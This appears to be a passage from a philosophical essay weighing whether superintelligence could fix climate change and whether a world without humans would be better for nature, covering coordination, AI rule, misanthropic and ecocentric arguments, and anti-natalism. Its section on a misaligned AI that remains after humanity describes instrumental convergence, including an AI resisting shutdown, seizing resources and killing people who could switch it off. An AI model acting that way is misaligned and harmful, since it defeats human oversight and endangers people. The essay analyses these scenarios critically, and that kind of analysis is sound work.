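Waiting for a breakthrough would make warming worse, because warming depends on the total amount of CO2 that people have emitted. *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (Dotson, 2026) compares two simplified futures for the United States. In one, emissions fall quickly from now and reach zero in 2050. In the other, the country waits for a breakthrough before cutting emissions dramatically, and emits more than four times as much in total. This multiple depends heavily on how long the wait lasts. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 25 years, they add up to 12.5 years' worth at today's rate. If they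 stay at today's rate for ten years before the same decline, the total is 22.5 years' worth, or 1.8 times as much. That multiple is smaller than Dotson's but still means a great deal of extra warming, which no later invention would undo unless people paid for carbon removal.

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026) that help from AI with climate change would arrive too late. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. They say the world must cut emissions by 18 per cent before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe, and they see little reason to expect AGI by then. They dispute a paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI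 research will be fully automated by 2028 and that superhuman AI will rapidly follow.

They argue that nobody knows how to achieve AGI, because anyone who knew would have done so already. This is weak, since engineers can know roughly how to build something long before they finish it. Their stronger argument is that progress could get stuck at any of several points, such as hardware or data. But their conclusion about the climate hardly depends on who is right. If Chan and colleagues' forecast came true in 2028, people would have about two years left in the decade to design, finance and build whatever the AI proposed.

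Technology that arrived in 2040 would be too late for many of the climate goals governments have set, but it could still prevent much of the warming that later emissions would have caused. The delay is a good reason not to wait for superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would help.

### Whether the obstacle is political

Critics also say the technologists misunderstand the problem. Dotson, an energy modeller at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that we already have the technology to solve climate change. He blames slow progress on fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will. He doubts that AI can supply political will, because changing policy means building coalitions and winning public support.

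Friedman (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* that climate change is a "willpower problem" rather than an information problem. He imagines people in 2035 who, after a $15 trillion investment, ask a superintelligence how to live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to decarbonise the economy at once, which would take more than $6 trillion of investment a year, and adds that they have had the plan since the early 2020s.

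Friedman's story is funny, but he wrote the superintelligence's lines, and he has it say nothing new. Altman and Amodei expect a superintelligence to discover things that aren't in the existing plan. The cost Friedman estimates depends partly on technology, so if a superintelligence found a way to do the same job for $1 trillion a year, people would need much less willpower.

The best reply to the critics is that cheap technology changes the politics. Solar power is a good test, because its falling cost has given governments and companies a cleaner, cheaper option without any superintelligence. Dotson himself writes that the falling costs of solar panels and wind turbines have made renewables one of the world's fastest-growing energy sources. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, finds that clean energy can now compete with fossil fuels on cost, and expects the global transition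 to continue even if US policy turns against it.

US policy turned against clean energy. Heatmap (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Trump administration proposed to scrap the endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that established the federal government's legal right to limit greenhouse gases. According to Dotson, clean energy projects still had a strong year. Cheap solar power evidently hadn't ended the administration's opposition, but it had made that opposition less important, because developers could make money without the administration's support.

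Warming could still reach 2.8°C by the end of the century, according to a United Nations report cited by Hattiangadi and colleagues. Cheap solar panels don't make steel cheap or carry electricity from deserts to cities. According to Friedman, China is erecting twice as much solar and wind capacity as all other countries combined. It has also built the largest network of ultra-high-voltage lines to move the power. Friedman takes this as evidence of what a determined government can do, but it's equally good evidence of what a government will do once the equipment is cheap and its own industry profits. The economist Gernot Wagner (2023) thinks techno-optimists should be the loudest advocates of climate policy, because technology needs policies that guide investment towards it.

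Amodei observes that people mostly adopt new technology when each can choose it individually, whereas technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. By that standard, a superintelligence could do a lot for solar roofs, electric cars and meat substitutes. It could do less for power lines and reactors, which need permits, and least for carbon removal, which needs a government to pay for it. Public consent matters to AI companies too. Schmidt (2026), writing about data centres and household electricity bills, warns that if people believe a technology is "being built on their backs", the backlash is hard to reverse.

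### Coordination

Where invention isn't enough, countries have to agree, though not all of them need to take part. In the example, if every country in a group carries out the cut at a cost of 10, each receives 0.5 per member, so each comes out ahead once the group has 21 members. If invention halves the cost, 11 members are enough, and at a cost of 1, three are. Cheaper technology therefore makes agreement easier even while agreement is still needed, and a modest invention could give a hopeless negotiation a good chance of success.

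AI could help with the negotiation itself. Michalak and Platt (2026) describe climate science, cutting emissions and adapting to warming as constrained optimisation problems, in which people seek the best result within fixed limits and with imperfect knowledge. A superintelligence should be very good at this. Given a target and a list of what each government refuses to accept, it could search millions of possible treaties for one that leaves every party better off.

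But governments also argue about the target and the limits. If all 100 countries cut their emissions, they share a total gain of 4,000, which they can divide in many ways through payments to one another. Each would like a larger share, and if every government had a superhuman negotiator, each negotiator would push for its own side. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will systematically favour peace or democracy, because conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides. Bargaining over emissions is also adversarial, though gentler than war. A persuasive AI could help a climate campaign or an oil company.

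Better forecasts would weaken the excuse that nobody knows how bad warming will be. But they might also convince a cold country that it has little to lose, giving it less reason to join a climate agreement.

AI could help most with monitoring. Countries are more willing to keep a promise if they can see others keeping theirs, and AI can already find methane leaks in satellite images. If it could track every power station and forest, no government could cheat for long without others knowing, but the others would still have to respond. Suppose that 99 countries in the example keep their promises and one cheats. The 99 each gain 39.5, even though the cheating costs each of them 0.5. If they punish the cheat by abandoning their own cuts, they each lose that 39.5, so the cheat can guess that they won't do it. A tariff on its exports would cost them less and be a more believable threat. An AI can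 recommend a tariff, but it can't make a government willing to impose one and put up with complaints from its own importers.

Dotson cites the Manhattan Project, which developed a nuclear reactor within about three years of the discovery of fission, and the Apollo programme to show what governments can do when they commit themselves. These are poor models for climate policy, since each was mainly the project of a single government that paid for it and expected to benefit. His other example, the international cooperation that is healing the ozone layer, is much closer to the climate problem. Countries solved a global public-goods problem in that case without AI. This counts against the strong reading of step 2, on which people can't stop harming the planet, and suggests that people can coordinate when the cost is low enough.

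Invention could even make it too easy for governments to act without agreement. If an AI found a very cheap way to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, a single government could afford to use it. That would solve the problem of who pays, but the government would be choosing the temperature for everyone else, which would create a new problem of who decides. Nielsen recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann worried about climate control as early as 1955, in an essay where he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie close together everywhere.

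### Rule

A ruler with power over all 100 countries could end the deadlock by ordering every country to cut. Each would give up 10 and receive 50, and none could keep the 10 by leaving the cuts to others. This solution depends far more on the ruler's power than on its intelligence, since an unintelligent ruler could give the same order as long as every country had to obey.

Intelligence would matter more in the real world, where a ruler would have to decide which mines to close, whom to compensate and how much farmland to cover with solar panels. Economists have long argued over whether a central planner could know enough to run a whole economy without markets, which is known as the socialist calculation problem. Amodei is somewhat sceptical that an AI could solve it. He finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could help poor countries grow quickly, but he doesn't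 think governments will, or should, hand economic policy over to an AI.

No amount of knowledge would settle conflicts between values, either. Dotson observes that climate policy involves trade-offs between cost, reliability, fairness and emissions, and that these reflect values nobody can simply optimise. An AI could predict very accurately what would happen if a government kept electricity cheap for poor households now or spared people in 2080 a hotter summer, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's interests. Dotson worries that even today officials could hide behind a policy written by a language model, using its apparent authority to dismiss the public's concerns.

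Suppose, though, that the AI weighed everything wisely and its orders were right. If people could overrule it, it would be an adviser, and the old problem would return as soon as an order became unpopular or a country saw a chance to save its 10. If they couldn't, the AI would solve the climate problem, but it would do so by taking away people's ability to reject good advice, which they need in order to govern themselves.

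A possible compromise is to delegate only limited powers to an AI. A group of countries could let it set a carbon price within an agreed range, much as many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates. Each parliament could withdraw, which would preserve self-government but also let a country leave when the price became inconvenient. The arrangement might well work better than today's treaties, but it would still have all the limits of coordination between countries.

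A defender of AI rule can answer that self-government already fails the people who suffer most from climate change. Future generations can't vote, and a farmer in Bangladesh can't vote in American elections, so the defender can ask why voters in rich countries should have the right to go on harming them. This is a serious argument, and it supports firm limits on what one group may do to another. But courts and treaties can set such limits while leaving people free to decide other matters, whereas a ruler strong enough to force every country to comply with them could force those countries to do anything else as well. If it later made a mistake about food or medicine, nobody could remove it, and the people it took power to help wouldn't govern themselves either.

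The leading advocates of superintelligence reject compulsion. At the summit in India, Altman said that some people wanted "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer" and that we shouldn't accept the trade. According to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*, he described a good future as one of liberty, democracy and widespread human agency. Amodei doesn't think it is ethical to coerce people who refuse the benefits of AI. But if both men rule out compulsion, they can't promise that a superintelligence will fix the climate, only that it will offer cheaper technology and better advice, which people may not use.

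Someone who despairs of human politics might still conclude that only compulsion will work. That conclusion would support ruling people, but it gives no reason to want them gone. In the example, the ruler's order leaves all 100 countries in place and makes each of them 40 better off.

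## The ecological case for a world without people

The ruler in that example leaves every country better off, but the sum includes only what people gain and lose, not what happens to pigs or rainforests. Many of those who would welcome a world without people think humans do most of their harm to other living things, and that this harm is too great for any gain in human welfare to make up for.

### The misanthropic argument

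David Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, argues that we should stop having children because of what those children will do to others. (His better-known asymmetry argument concerns harm to the children themselves.) "Misanthropic" here refers to a verdict on humanity as a whole, and someone can reach it without hating anybody. The argument runs:

1. If a species inflicts enormous suffering and kills on a huge scale, and will probably go on doing so, we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of it.
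2. Humans are such a species.
3. So we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

A presumptive duty holds unless there is a good enough reason to act otherwise. To support the first premise, Benatar asks us to imagine people breeding an animal as destructive as humans. Everyone would condemn the breeders. The duty in the premise is only to refrain from breeding, and it does not permit anyone to kill or sterilise others.

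For the second premise he cites genocides, everyday cruelty, pollution and, above all, the treatment of animals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted over 63 billion land animals slaughtered for food each year and about 104 billion aquatic animals killed for food and other uses. Both figures are now too low. Statistics from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization show that more than 80 billion land animals, mostly chickens, are slaughtered each year, or about ten for every person alive. Fisheries record their catch by weight, so nobody knows the number of fish. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke divided the recorded weights by the typical weight of a fish of each species, and estimate that people caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019.

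Species loss is harder to measure. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that around a million animal and plant species face extinction, and that species are dying out at least tens to hundreds of times faster than they did on average over the past 10 million years. The figure of a million is an extrapolation, because biologists have examined only a small share of all species. By late 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed about 172,600 species and classed more than 48,600 as threatened. It has recorded only about 900 extinctions since 1500. Most of the feared extinctions therefore have not happened yet, and some can be avoided.

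Benatar considers the objection that people also do good. He thinks the good would have to outweigh the harm to billions of animals as well as to other people, and he doubts that saving two lives would make up for even one violent murder. He also refuses to count benefits to future generations, because those generations wouldn't exist if everyone obeyed the duty. But then harm to future generations should be excluded for the same reason, unless we already accept his asymmetry. That leaves harm to people now alive, to animals and to the environment.

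The harm a child will cause to animals depends heavily on how the child lives. Benatar estimates that an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. A vegan eats none, although growing crops also kills some animals. If lab-grown meat became cheaper than chicken, as Amodei hopes, nearly everyone would eat fewer animals, even if their moral views stayed the same. The first premise allows for this, since it applies only to a species that will probably go on causing harm. Benatar's argument therefore relies on the same forecast as step 2. Its conclusion is also about what prospective parents should do, so a further argument is needed to show that a world without people would be better.

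### What Shakespeare is worth

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May (2018) compares a world with humans to one without them, and tentatively concludes that our extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He uses "tragedy" in the theatrical sense, in which a character such as Oedipus or King Lear does something seriously wrong but still has our sympathy.

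May says people harm animals in three ways. We change the climate, take over habitats, and breed many millions of animals for factory farms, where they suffer until we slaughter them. He sees no reason to expect these harms to decrease soon. Next Big Idea Club's *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his later book, gives details from pig farming, such as the castration of male piglets without pain relief. May weighs these harms against our capacity for wonder, our art and our science. He argues that the world would lose something when these ended, even with nobody left to miss them, because we value them for the good we think is in them.

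To weigh the two sides, he asks how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to preserve Shakespeare's works. He thinks one innocent life would be too many. If a bomb threatened the Louvre, few of us would save the paintings instead of several visitors. He infers that art and science can't be worth the torment of so many animals, unless there is a profound moral gap between animals and us.

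The question about Shakespeare is weaker evidence than May needs. Most people would also refuse to kill one innocent person to save five, and they don't conclude that five lives are worth less than one. They may be following a rule against killing, in which case their refusal is weak evidence of how much things are worth. The Louvre example avoids this problem, because the rescuers only choose what to save. But it still weighs lives against objects, and the essay leaves out the friendships and ordinary good days that future people would have if humanity survived.

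May's 2024 book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, does count the happiness of future people. According to *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, Ian James Kidd's review in Daily Philosophy, May wants us to add up that happiness and subtract the suffering those people would inflict on other animals. He also now says that the world might be better off without us if we can't find a more morally sensitive way to live. This condition partly concedes the point of *Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018), which replied to his essay by asking why we don't just stop destroying the world. May and his critic can now agree that a reformed humanity should stay, but they disagree about how likely reform is.

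People who judge humanity very harshly can still disagree about what to do. Kidd describes the work of David E. Cooper, who documents how deeply failings such as greed, cruelty and mindlessness are built into human practices. Cooper thinks this is enough to condemn us, without weighing human happiness against animal misery. Yet he rejects extinction as nihilistic and unrealistic. Other misanthropes campaign for reform, or try to live quietly without taking much part in the wrongs around them.

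### The last man

Benatar and May are mainly concerned with creatures that can suffer. Ecocentrists hold that species, forests and whole ecosystems also have intrinsic value, meaning they matter for their own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, the field began in the early 1970s as a challenge to anthropocentrism, the assumption that humans are morally superior to everything else on Earth.

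The most famous thought experiment in the ecological case comes from Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan. In The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment*, the last human being knows that humanity will end when he dies, and he spends his remaining time painlessly killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. Most people feel that this is wrong. But he harms no other human, so a theory that counts only human interests can't easily explain why it would be wrong. Routley concluded that we need an ethic in which nature matters for its own sake.

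In the example, the last man destroys both animals and plants. Someone who cares only about sentient creatures can object to killing the animals, because even a painless death deprives an animal of the rest of its life. A case that tests only ecocentrism would be one where the animals are already gone and the last man cuts down the last redwoods just before he dies. Many people still disapprove, though less confidently. Some of them may be judging the man's callousness rather than the loss of the trees.

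Even if Routley is right, his last man example shows only that nature would have value without us, not that nature, or the world as a whole, would have more value without us than with us. We can think it wrong to burn down an empty house and also think the house is better with a family in it. To conclude that human extinction would be better, an ecocentrist must also claim that people take away more value than they add.

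The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) argues that the species going extinct together outweigh humanity, even if humanity counts for 100,000 times as much as any other species. The arithmetic holds if we use IPBES's figure of a million threatened species. But VHEMT gives no reason for choosing that weight, and the comparison assumes that all those species would survive if humans went extinct and that none would if we stayed. Neither is likely, because some populations are already too small to recover and conservation has saved other species.

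A more radical ecocentrist could refuse to give humans extra weight. According to The New Atlantis, the deep ecologists of the 1980s held that everything in nature has equal value in principle, but knew that nobody could fully live by this in a world where animals eat one another. They usually let people damage nature to meet "vital needs", an exception that critics have attacked as hidden anthropocentrism. Lynch and Wells point to a "more chilling reading" without any human bias, in which our survival would have no special claim when it conflicted with the survival of others.

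### Better for whom

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) says that once humans stop breeding, the biosphere can "return to good health". Health has a clear meaning for a dog, which can feel ill and whose organs work together to keep it alive, but its meaning is much less clear for an ecosystem. When a lake slowly fills with silt and becomes a marsh, fish lose and frogs gain, but the ecosystem itself doesn't feel better or worse.

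Wild animals that can feel would be literally better or worse off without humans. Elephants would benefit from more room to roam, and whales from no longer being hit by ships. City pigeons would be worse off because they depend on our waste. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) acknowledges that a couple of dozen species, including the crab louse, live only on human bodies and would die out with us. It calls this tragic but unavoidable.

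If people died out gradually, billions of chickens and other factory-farmed animals would never be born. An animal that never exists isn't better off as a result, so we can't say this would benefit any particular animal. But the world would contain less misery, and this seems a very good reason to prefer it.

An ecocentrist can likewise say that a world with more forests is better, although not better for anyone. This is coherent, but May defends art and science in the same way. If an unseen forest makes the world better, ecocentrists can't dismiss music or mathematics just because nobody would be left to miss them. Ecocentrists who rely on this kind of value therefore have to count what would be lost with humanity, as further-loss theorists do, and argue that nature's gain would be greater.

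### Unequal responsibility

People differ greatly in how much they damage the planet. The richest tenth of the world's population causes roughly half of all CO2 emissions, and industrial animal farming developed in rich countries. A subsistence farmer in Malawi has contributed almost nothing to the damage, yet human extinction would eliminate her descendants as well as an oil executive's.

Extinction is awkward to defend as a punishment. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* lists the view that humanity deserves to die out for its atrocities, and May suggests in his book that extinction could be a "proper retribution". But a punishment ought to fall on the guilty, and this one would fall partly on people who did little harm, or treat a species as deserving extinction when most of its future members haven't done anything yet.

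May responds to the point about inequality by arguing that poorer countries tend to adopt the habits of richer ones as they grow. VHEMT adds that the harm began long before industry, since the fossil record shows a burst of extinctions each time *Homo sapiens* reached a new continent. Both points have some force, but countries at similar levels of wealth differ greatly in how much meat they eat and how much carbon they emit, which suggests that much of the harm comes from practices people could change.

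A smaller population would also help. "Is an ethic of biodiversity enough?", published in *The Conversation*, calls for a dramatic reduction and asks how much human presence would be enough. VHEMT's supporters also favour a sustainable population, but its committed volunteers want extinction because they see it as the only sure way to stop us from breeding back to today's numbers. They point out that there may once have been fewer than 10,000 of us.

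That fear looks less reasonable now than when Les Knight founded the movement. The world's population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent a year, and UN demographers expect the total to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In more than half of all countries, women already have too few children to sustain the population in the long run. Where women have schooling and contraception, birth rates have mostly fallen and stayed low. Birth rates may not stay low for thousands of years, but VHEMT's argument depends on it being almost certain that they won't.

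### Wild animals

Human extinction would end the suffering that people cause, but much of the suffering on Earth has other causes. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season. In a stable population, on average only two of all her offspring survive to replace her and her mate. The others starve, fall ill or get eaten, most of them very young. Many smaller animals breed in a similar way. We don't know whether a newly hatched fish can suffer. If it can, even slightly, then most wild creatures that can suffer die young, and many more would do so in a recovering ocean.

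May accepts that nature is no "Valhalla of peace and harmony" but replies that no other species preys on animals as deeply or as widely as we do. This is true, and it supports the charge against humanity. But to know whether a world without humans would contain less suffering, we would have to compare the harm we cause with the harm from all the parasites, famines and predators that would take our place. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, thinks there is so much suffering on Earth that it is an open question whether even the planet's continued existence is valuable.

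The two branches of the ecological case lead to different conclusions here. An ecocentrist wants wolves to return, regardless of how that affects the deer. Someone who mainly wants less suffering may prefer a car park to a rainforest, at least if rainforest animals have lives that aren't worth living. Nobody has shown that they do. Animals that die young are easy to count, but it's hard to say how good an animal's life is from day to day.

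People are also the only animals that have tried to help other animals. In the discussion below *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a self-described anti-natalist speaks of an "immense ocean of non-human suffering" and asks who would take care of it if we didn't. European governments have largely rid the western half of the continent of fox rabies by scattering vaccine bait. They wanted to protect people and pets, but they also spared foxes an awful death. This benefit is tiny compared with the harm we do to chickens, but it shows that people can treat a disease in wild animals over a large area, whereas evolution has no tendency to relieve suffering for its own sake.

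Humans also repair ecological damage. Conservationists have cleared invasive rats from islands where the rats were eating seabird chicks, and have rebuilt the California condor population from about two dozen birds. Some species survive only in zoos or botanical gardens and would probably die out without people to keep them. Kidd wonders whether we ought to stay and repair at least some of the damage we have done, though he grants that we are more inclined to do damage than to repair it.

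### If people vanished and nothing replaced them

Knight's original forecast was modest. In *These Exit Times* (1991), the movement's first newsletter, he wrote that surviving wildlife would begin to repopulate and wilderness would expand. Good evidence for this comes from the exclusion zone around the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which people abandoned after the 1986 accident. Elk, deer and boar are about as common there as in uncontaminated reserves nearby, and wolves are far more common. Radiation harms animals, but farming and hunting had apparently done more to keep their numbers down.

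Other damage would last much longer, as the following rough timescales show.

| Change after people disappear | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Most of the extra methane in the air breaks down | A few decades |
| Forest on abandoned tropical farmland regains most of its variety of trees | Several decades |
| The same forest regains most of its mass | More than a century |
| Oceans and plants absorb most of the extra CO2 | Centuries |
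| Chemical reactions with rocks remove nearly all the rest | Hundreds of thousands of years |
| Evolution replaces the lost diversity of species | Millions of years |

According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 15 to 40 per cent of the CO2 that people emit by 2100 would stay in the air for more than a thousand years. If emissions stopped, the Earth would stop warming fairly soon but would cool very slowly. Past emissions would go on damaging coral reefs and ice sheets long after the last person had died. People with cheap carbon removal could in principle bring the temperature down much faster.

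How people disappear also matters. If they vanished overnight, tens of billions of chickens, pigs and other farm animals would be trapped in sheds and cages without food or water, and most would die within days. Hundreds of nuclear reactors would lose the staff who keep their fuel cool. The slow decline VHEMT advocates would avoid this, since the last generations could empty the sheds and shut down the reactors. Someone who wants human extinction for the animals' sake thus has a strong reason to want it to be gradual, whereas an AI catastrophe might well be sudden.

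With those qualifications, it is true that wild nature would recover a great deal if people disappeared and nothing took our place. A very deadly pandemic or universal childlessness would lead to that future, but if an AI removed us, the AI would still be there.

### If a misaligned AI remained

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove as many mathematical theorems as possible. It can prove more with more computers, and computers need metals, land and electricity, so the AI has a reason to acquire all of these. An AI whose goal was to build cars or preserve every photograph ever taken would have the same reason. Each would also have a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off. This tendency of very different goals to require the same means is called instrumental convergence.

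The theorem-proving AI could clear a forest without disliking it, because the forest takes up land and absorbs sunlight that could power computers. Unless the AI's goals favour keeping the forest, it has no reason to leave the trees alone. Farmers have cleared forests for much the same reason.

The argument has limits. An AI with a small, finite goal, such as making one cup of tea, gains little from a second power station. An AI may also care how it gets results, as people do when they refuse to steal, and so turn down resources that would help it. Others may also be able to stop an AI from taking what it has reason to acquire, but in this scenario it has already removed humans, the only ones who could. The argument establishes that such an AI would need a positive reason not to consume the biosphere, not that it would consume it.

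It could do terrible damage without touching a single tree. Almost all the energy that anyone uses ends up as heat. People now use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that heat comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible beside the 240 watts per square metre that the planet absorbs from the Sun. If an AI used a thousand times as much, the heat would be

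$$\frac{1000 \times 2\times 10^{13}}{5.1\times 10^{14}} \approx 39 \text{ watts per square metre.}$$

The Earth would have to get hotter until it radiated the extra heat into space. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, and the surface now averages about 288 kelvin (15°C), a first estimate of the warming is

$$288\left[\left(\frac{240+39}{240}\right)^{1/4}-1\right] \approx 11^\circ\text{C}.$$

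This leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which would make the warming much worse. A doubling of CO2 traps about 4 watts per square metre and warms the planet by around 3°C once feedbacks have acted. At that rate, 39 watts would cause nearly 30°C of warming. The rule can't be reliable so far beyond the conditions it describes, but either figure would be a disaster for most species now alive. Greenhouse gas emissions would not be the cause, so clean energy from fusion would not help.

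Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the Sun's energy would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need room. An average square metre of the Earth's surface receives about 185 watts of sunlight. If panels covered the entire planet, oceans included, and turned a fifth of that sunlight into electricity, they would yield some 19,000 terawatts, which is still just short of a thousandfold increase.

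A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. At 3 per cent growth a year it would take more than 230 years, but a self-replicating industry that doubled every year would get there in a decade.

### Whether an AI would spare one planet

An AI that wanted vast amounts of energy and material would do better to leave Earth. The planet catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the asteroids and other planets contain plenty of material. The AI could therefore leave the biosphere alone and lose almost nothing, so even a slight concern for living things might be enough to make it do so. Conservation is a common human value, and an AI that had learned its goals imperfectly from people might have picked up some of it.

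This is a serious reason for hope, so we can't treat the destruction of nature as certain. But an AI with no concern for nature wouldn't make even a sacrifice of one part in two billion. It would also need mines, factories and launch sites on Earth before it could use the resources of space, and much of the biosphere might be gone by the time sparing it required so little sacrifice.

Sparing people would also take little energy, since all 8 billion of us together use only 20 terawatts. An AI that cared enough to spare the forests would probably spare us too, unless it valued wildlife and not people. The ecological case for extinction by AI therefore needs a fairly specific kind of AI, one that removes humanity and then leaves the rest of nature alone. This is possible, but nobody should count on it. It could happen if, for example, a weak AI killed people because they could switch it off,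 and later had no reason to fear other animals.

According to The New Atlantis, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that robots and superintelligent AIs would spread through the universe and turn matter, living or dead, into material for computing. He seems to have thought they would simulate the natural world they had used up. An ecocentrist values the trees themselves, so a simulated forest would not make up for their loss, though it might satisfy someone who valued only information about trees.

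### If an AI caretaker remained

Suppose the AI that outlives us does have the goal of protecting nature. It could remove CO2 from the air, control invasive species and deflect asteroids, and it could keep doing so for far longer than any government has lasted. Ecologically, this is the most attractive of the three cases, and in theory it is better than a planet left to itself.

But "protect nature" isn't a precise instruction. An AI that tried to maximise the number of species might keep a few of each in tanks and clear the habitats. An AI that restored ecosystems would have to decide whether to return them to their state in 1900 or to their state before people first hunted mammoths. An AI told to prevent suffering might treat the wolves returning to Chernobyl as a problem, and perhaps replace predators with contraception for deer. People who sympathise with Benatar and people who sympathise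 with VHEMT might want the same AI to do opposite things.

Even if an AI caretaker chose well, the nature it managed would not be wild. The environmentalist Bill McKibben argued in 1989 that nature, in the sense of a realm outside human choice and action, had already ended. Those who mourn that realm want forests that nobody manages. Under an AI caretaker, every forest would exist only because the AI allowed it, and a wilderness where a machine decided which species lived and how warm the summers were would still be a kind of garden. The caretaker could avoid this by intervening very rarely, but then it could do less of the good that made it attractive.

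### The dilemma

Someone who thinks that AI strengthens the ecological case for a world without people faces a dilemma. If a superintelligence could and would repair the damage we have done to nature while we are still here, we don't need to disappear for nature's sake. If it couldn't or wouldn't, there is no assurance that nature would do better under its rule after we had gone.

An AI with the power to remove 8 billion people could also close factory farms and stop trawlers, so it could keep us from undoing its repairs without removing us. It would have to restrict our freedom, which would be a serious loss. But anyone who would accept our complete absence for the sake of other species can hardly object that restraining us is too harsh.

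A more promising reply is that even reformed people would take up space. They would still need to eat, and farming occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land. This leaves some ecological case for a world without people, but a much weaker one, because without animal products we could feed everyone on roughly a quarter of today's farmland and return an area larger than Africa to the wild. For a world without people to be better, the remaining harm would have to outweigh all the good in human lives and all the repairs that people and AI could make together. The essay in *The Conversation* suggests that a technologically reformed civilisation might also make positive contributions to global ecology. If those contributions exceeded the harm it caused, nature would be better off with people than without them.

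People are not certain to ruin the planet, which weakens the case for gambling on AI without assurance that it would do better. Governments now protect about 17 per cent of the world's land, at least on paper, and the forecasts for population and clean energy are better than they were in 1991. The gamble could also do more permanent damage than people have done so far. Life recovered from every past mass extinction over several million years when nothing prevented it, but an AI that took the sunlight for its own use could prevent recovery for as long as the AI lasted.

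The dilemma doesn't affect VHEMT's proposal, because voluntary childlessness doesn't depend on AI. But the movement's volunteers hope the planet will recover by itself after the last person dies, and a superintelligence that outlived us could prevent that.

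## The anti-natalist case for ending procreation

The four-step argument doesn't yet give a reason to prefer a world without people to one in which people have stopped doing harm. Anti-natalists can supply one, because they think that coming into existence is bad for a person and would still be bad if humanity closed every coal mine and factory farm.

Three German philosophers of the nineteenth century came close to this view. Arthur Schopenhauer thought that a blind will drives all living things, so that people swing between the pain of wanting things and boredom once they have them. His admirer Philipp Mainländer recommended celibacy. Eduard von Hartmann agreed that pain exceeds pleasure but thought celibacy would be useless, because nature would eventually produce another creature like us. He hoped that a more enlightened humanity would one day end the whole world.

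### Benatar's asymmetry

The modern debate is mostly about *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), in which Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that procreation is always wrong. His main argument compares an outcome in which a person exists with one in which that person never does.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good |
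| Pleasure | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad |

Hardly anyone disputes the left-hand column, but the claims in the right-hand column are controversial. Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it, and a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything.

Benatar explains in *Every Conceivable Harm*, his 2012 reply to critics, that the labels on the right compare the two outcomes in terms of X's interests. "Good" in (3) means better than the pain in (1), and "not bad" in (4) means no worse than the pleasure in (2). Never existing therefore has an advantage in the first row, and existing has none in the second. He concludes that never existing is better for X.

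This result holds however much pleasure a life contains and however little pain, as long as there is some. The philosopher David Boonin imagines a Lucky Child who will experience a million units of pleasure and only 100 units of pain. On Benatar's reasoning, even the Lucky Child would have been better off never existing. The only exception is a life with no pain at all, and Benatar thinks we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing.

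Benatar illustrates the second row with two people: Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who couldn't recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, yet Healthy is no worse off without it. Skott Brill objects that quick recovery is good only as a means to health, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar answers that pleasure is good in itself *for* beings who exist, which doesn't make it good for such beings to exist. He imagines "shmersons", creatures who would get enormous pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. None exist, and it seems bizarre to say that the world is worse for it.

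The example is persuasive partly because the pleasure is silly. If the missing creatures would have loved their children and written great music, a defender of the total view would readily say that the world is worse without them.

### Four ordinary judgements

Benatar doesn't simply ask readers to find the asymmetry obvious. He argues that it is the best explanation of four judgements that most of us already make:

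- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child. Nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that the child never existed.
- We are rightly sad about people who suffer in distant places, but we don't grieve that nobody is enjoying life on an uninhabited island.

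Spurrett rejects the first judgement in *Hooray for babies* because many religious people and nationalists believe in a duty to have children. Benatar replies that such people want children for the sake of God or the nation, not for the children's sake. His reply seems right. Most of his critics accept at least some of the four judgements but explain them differently.

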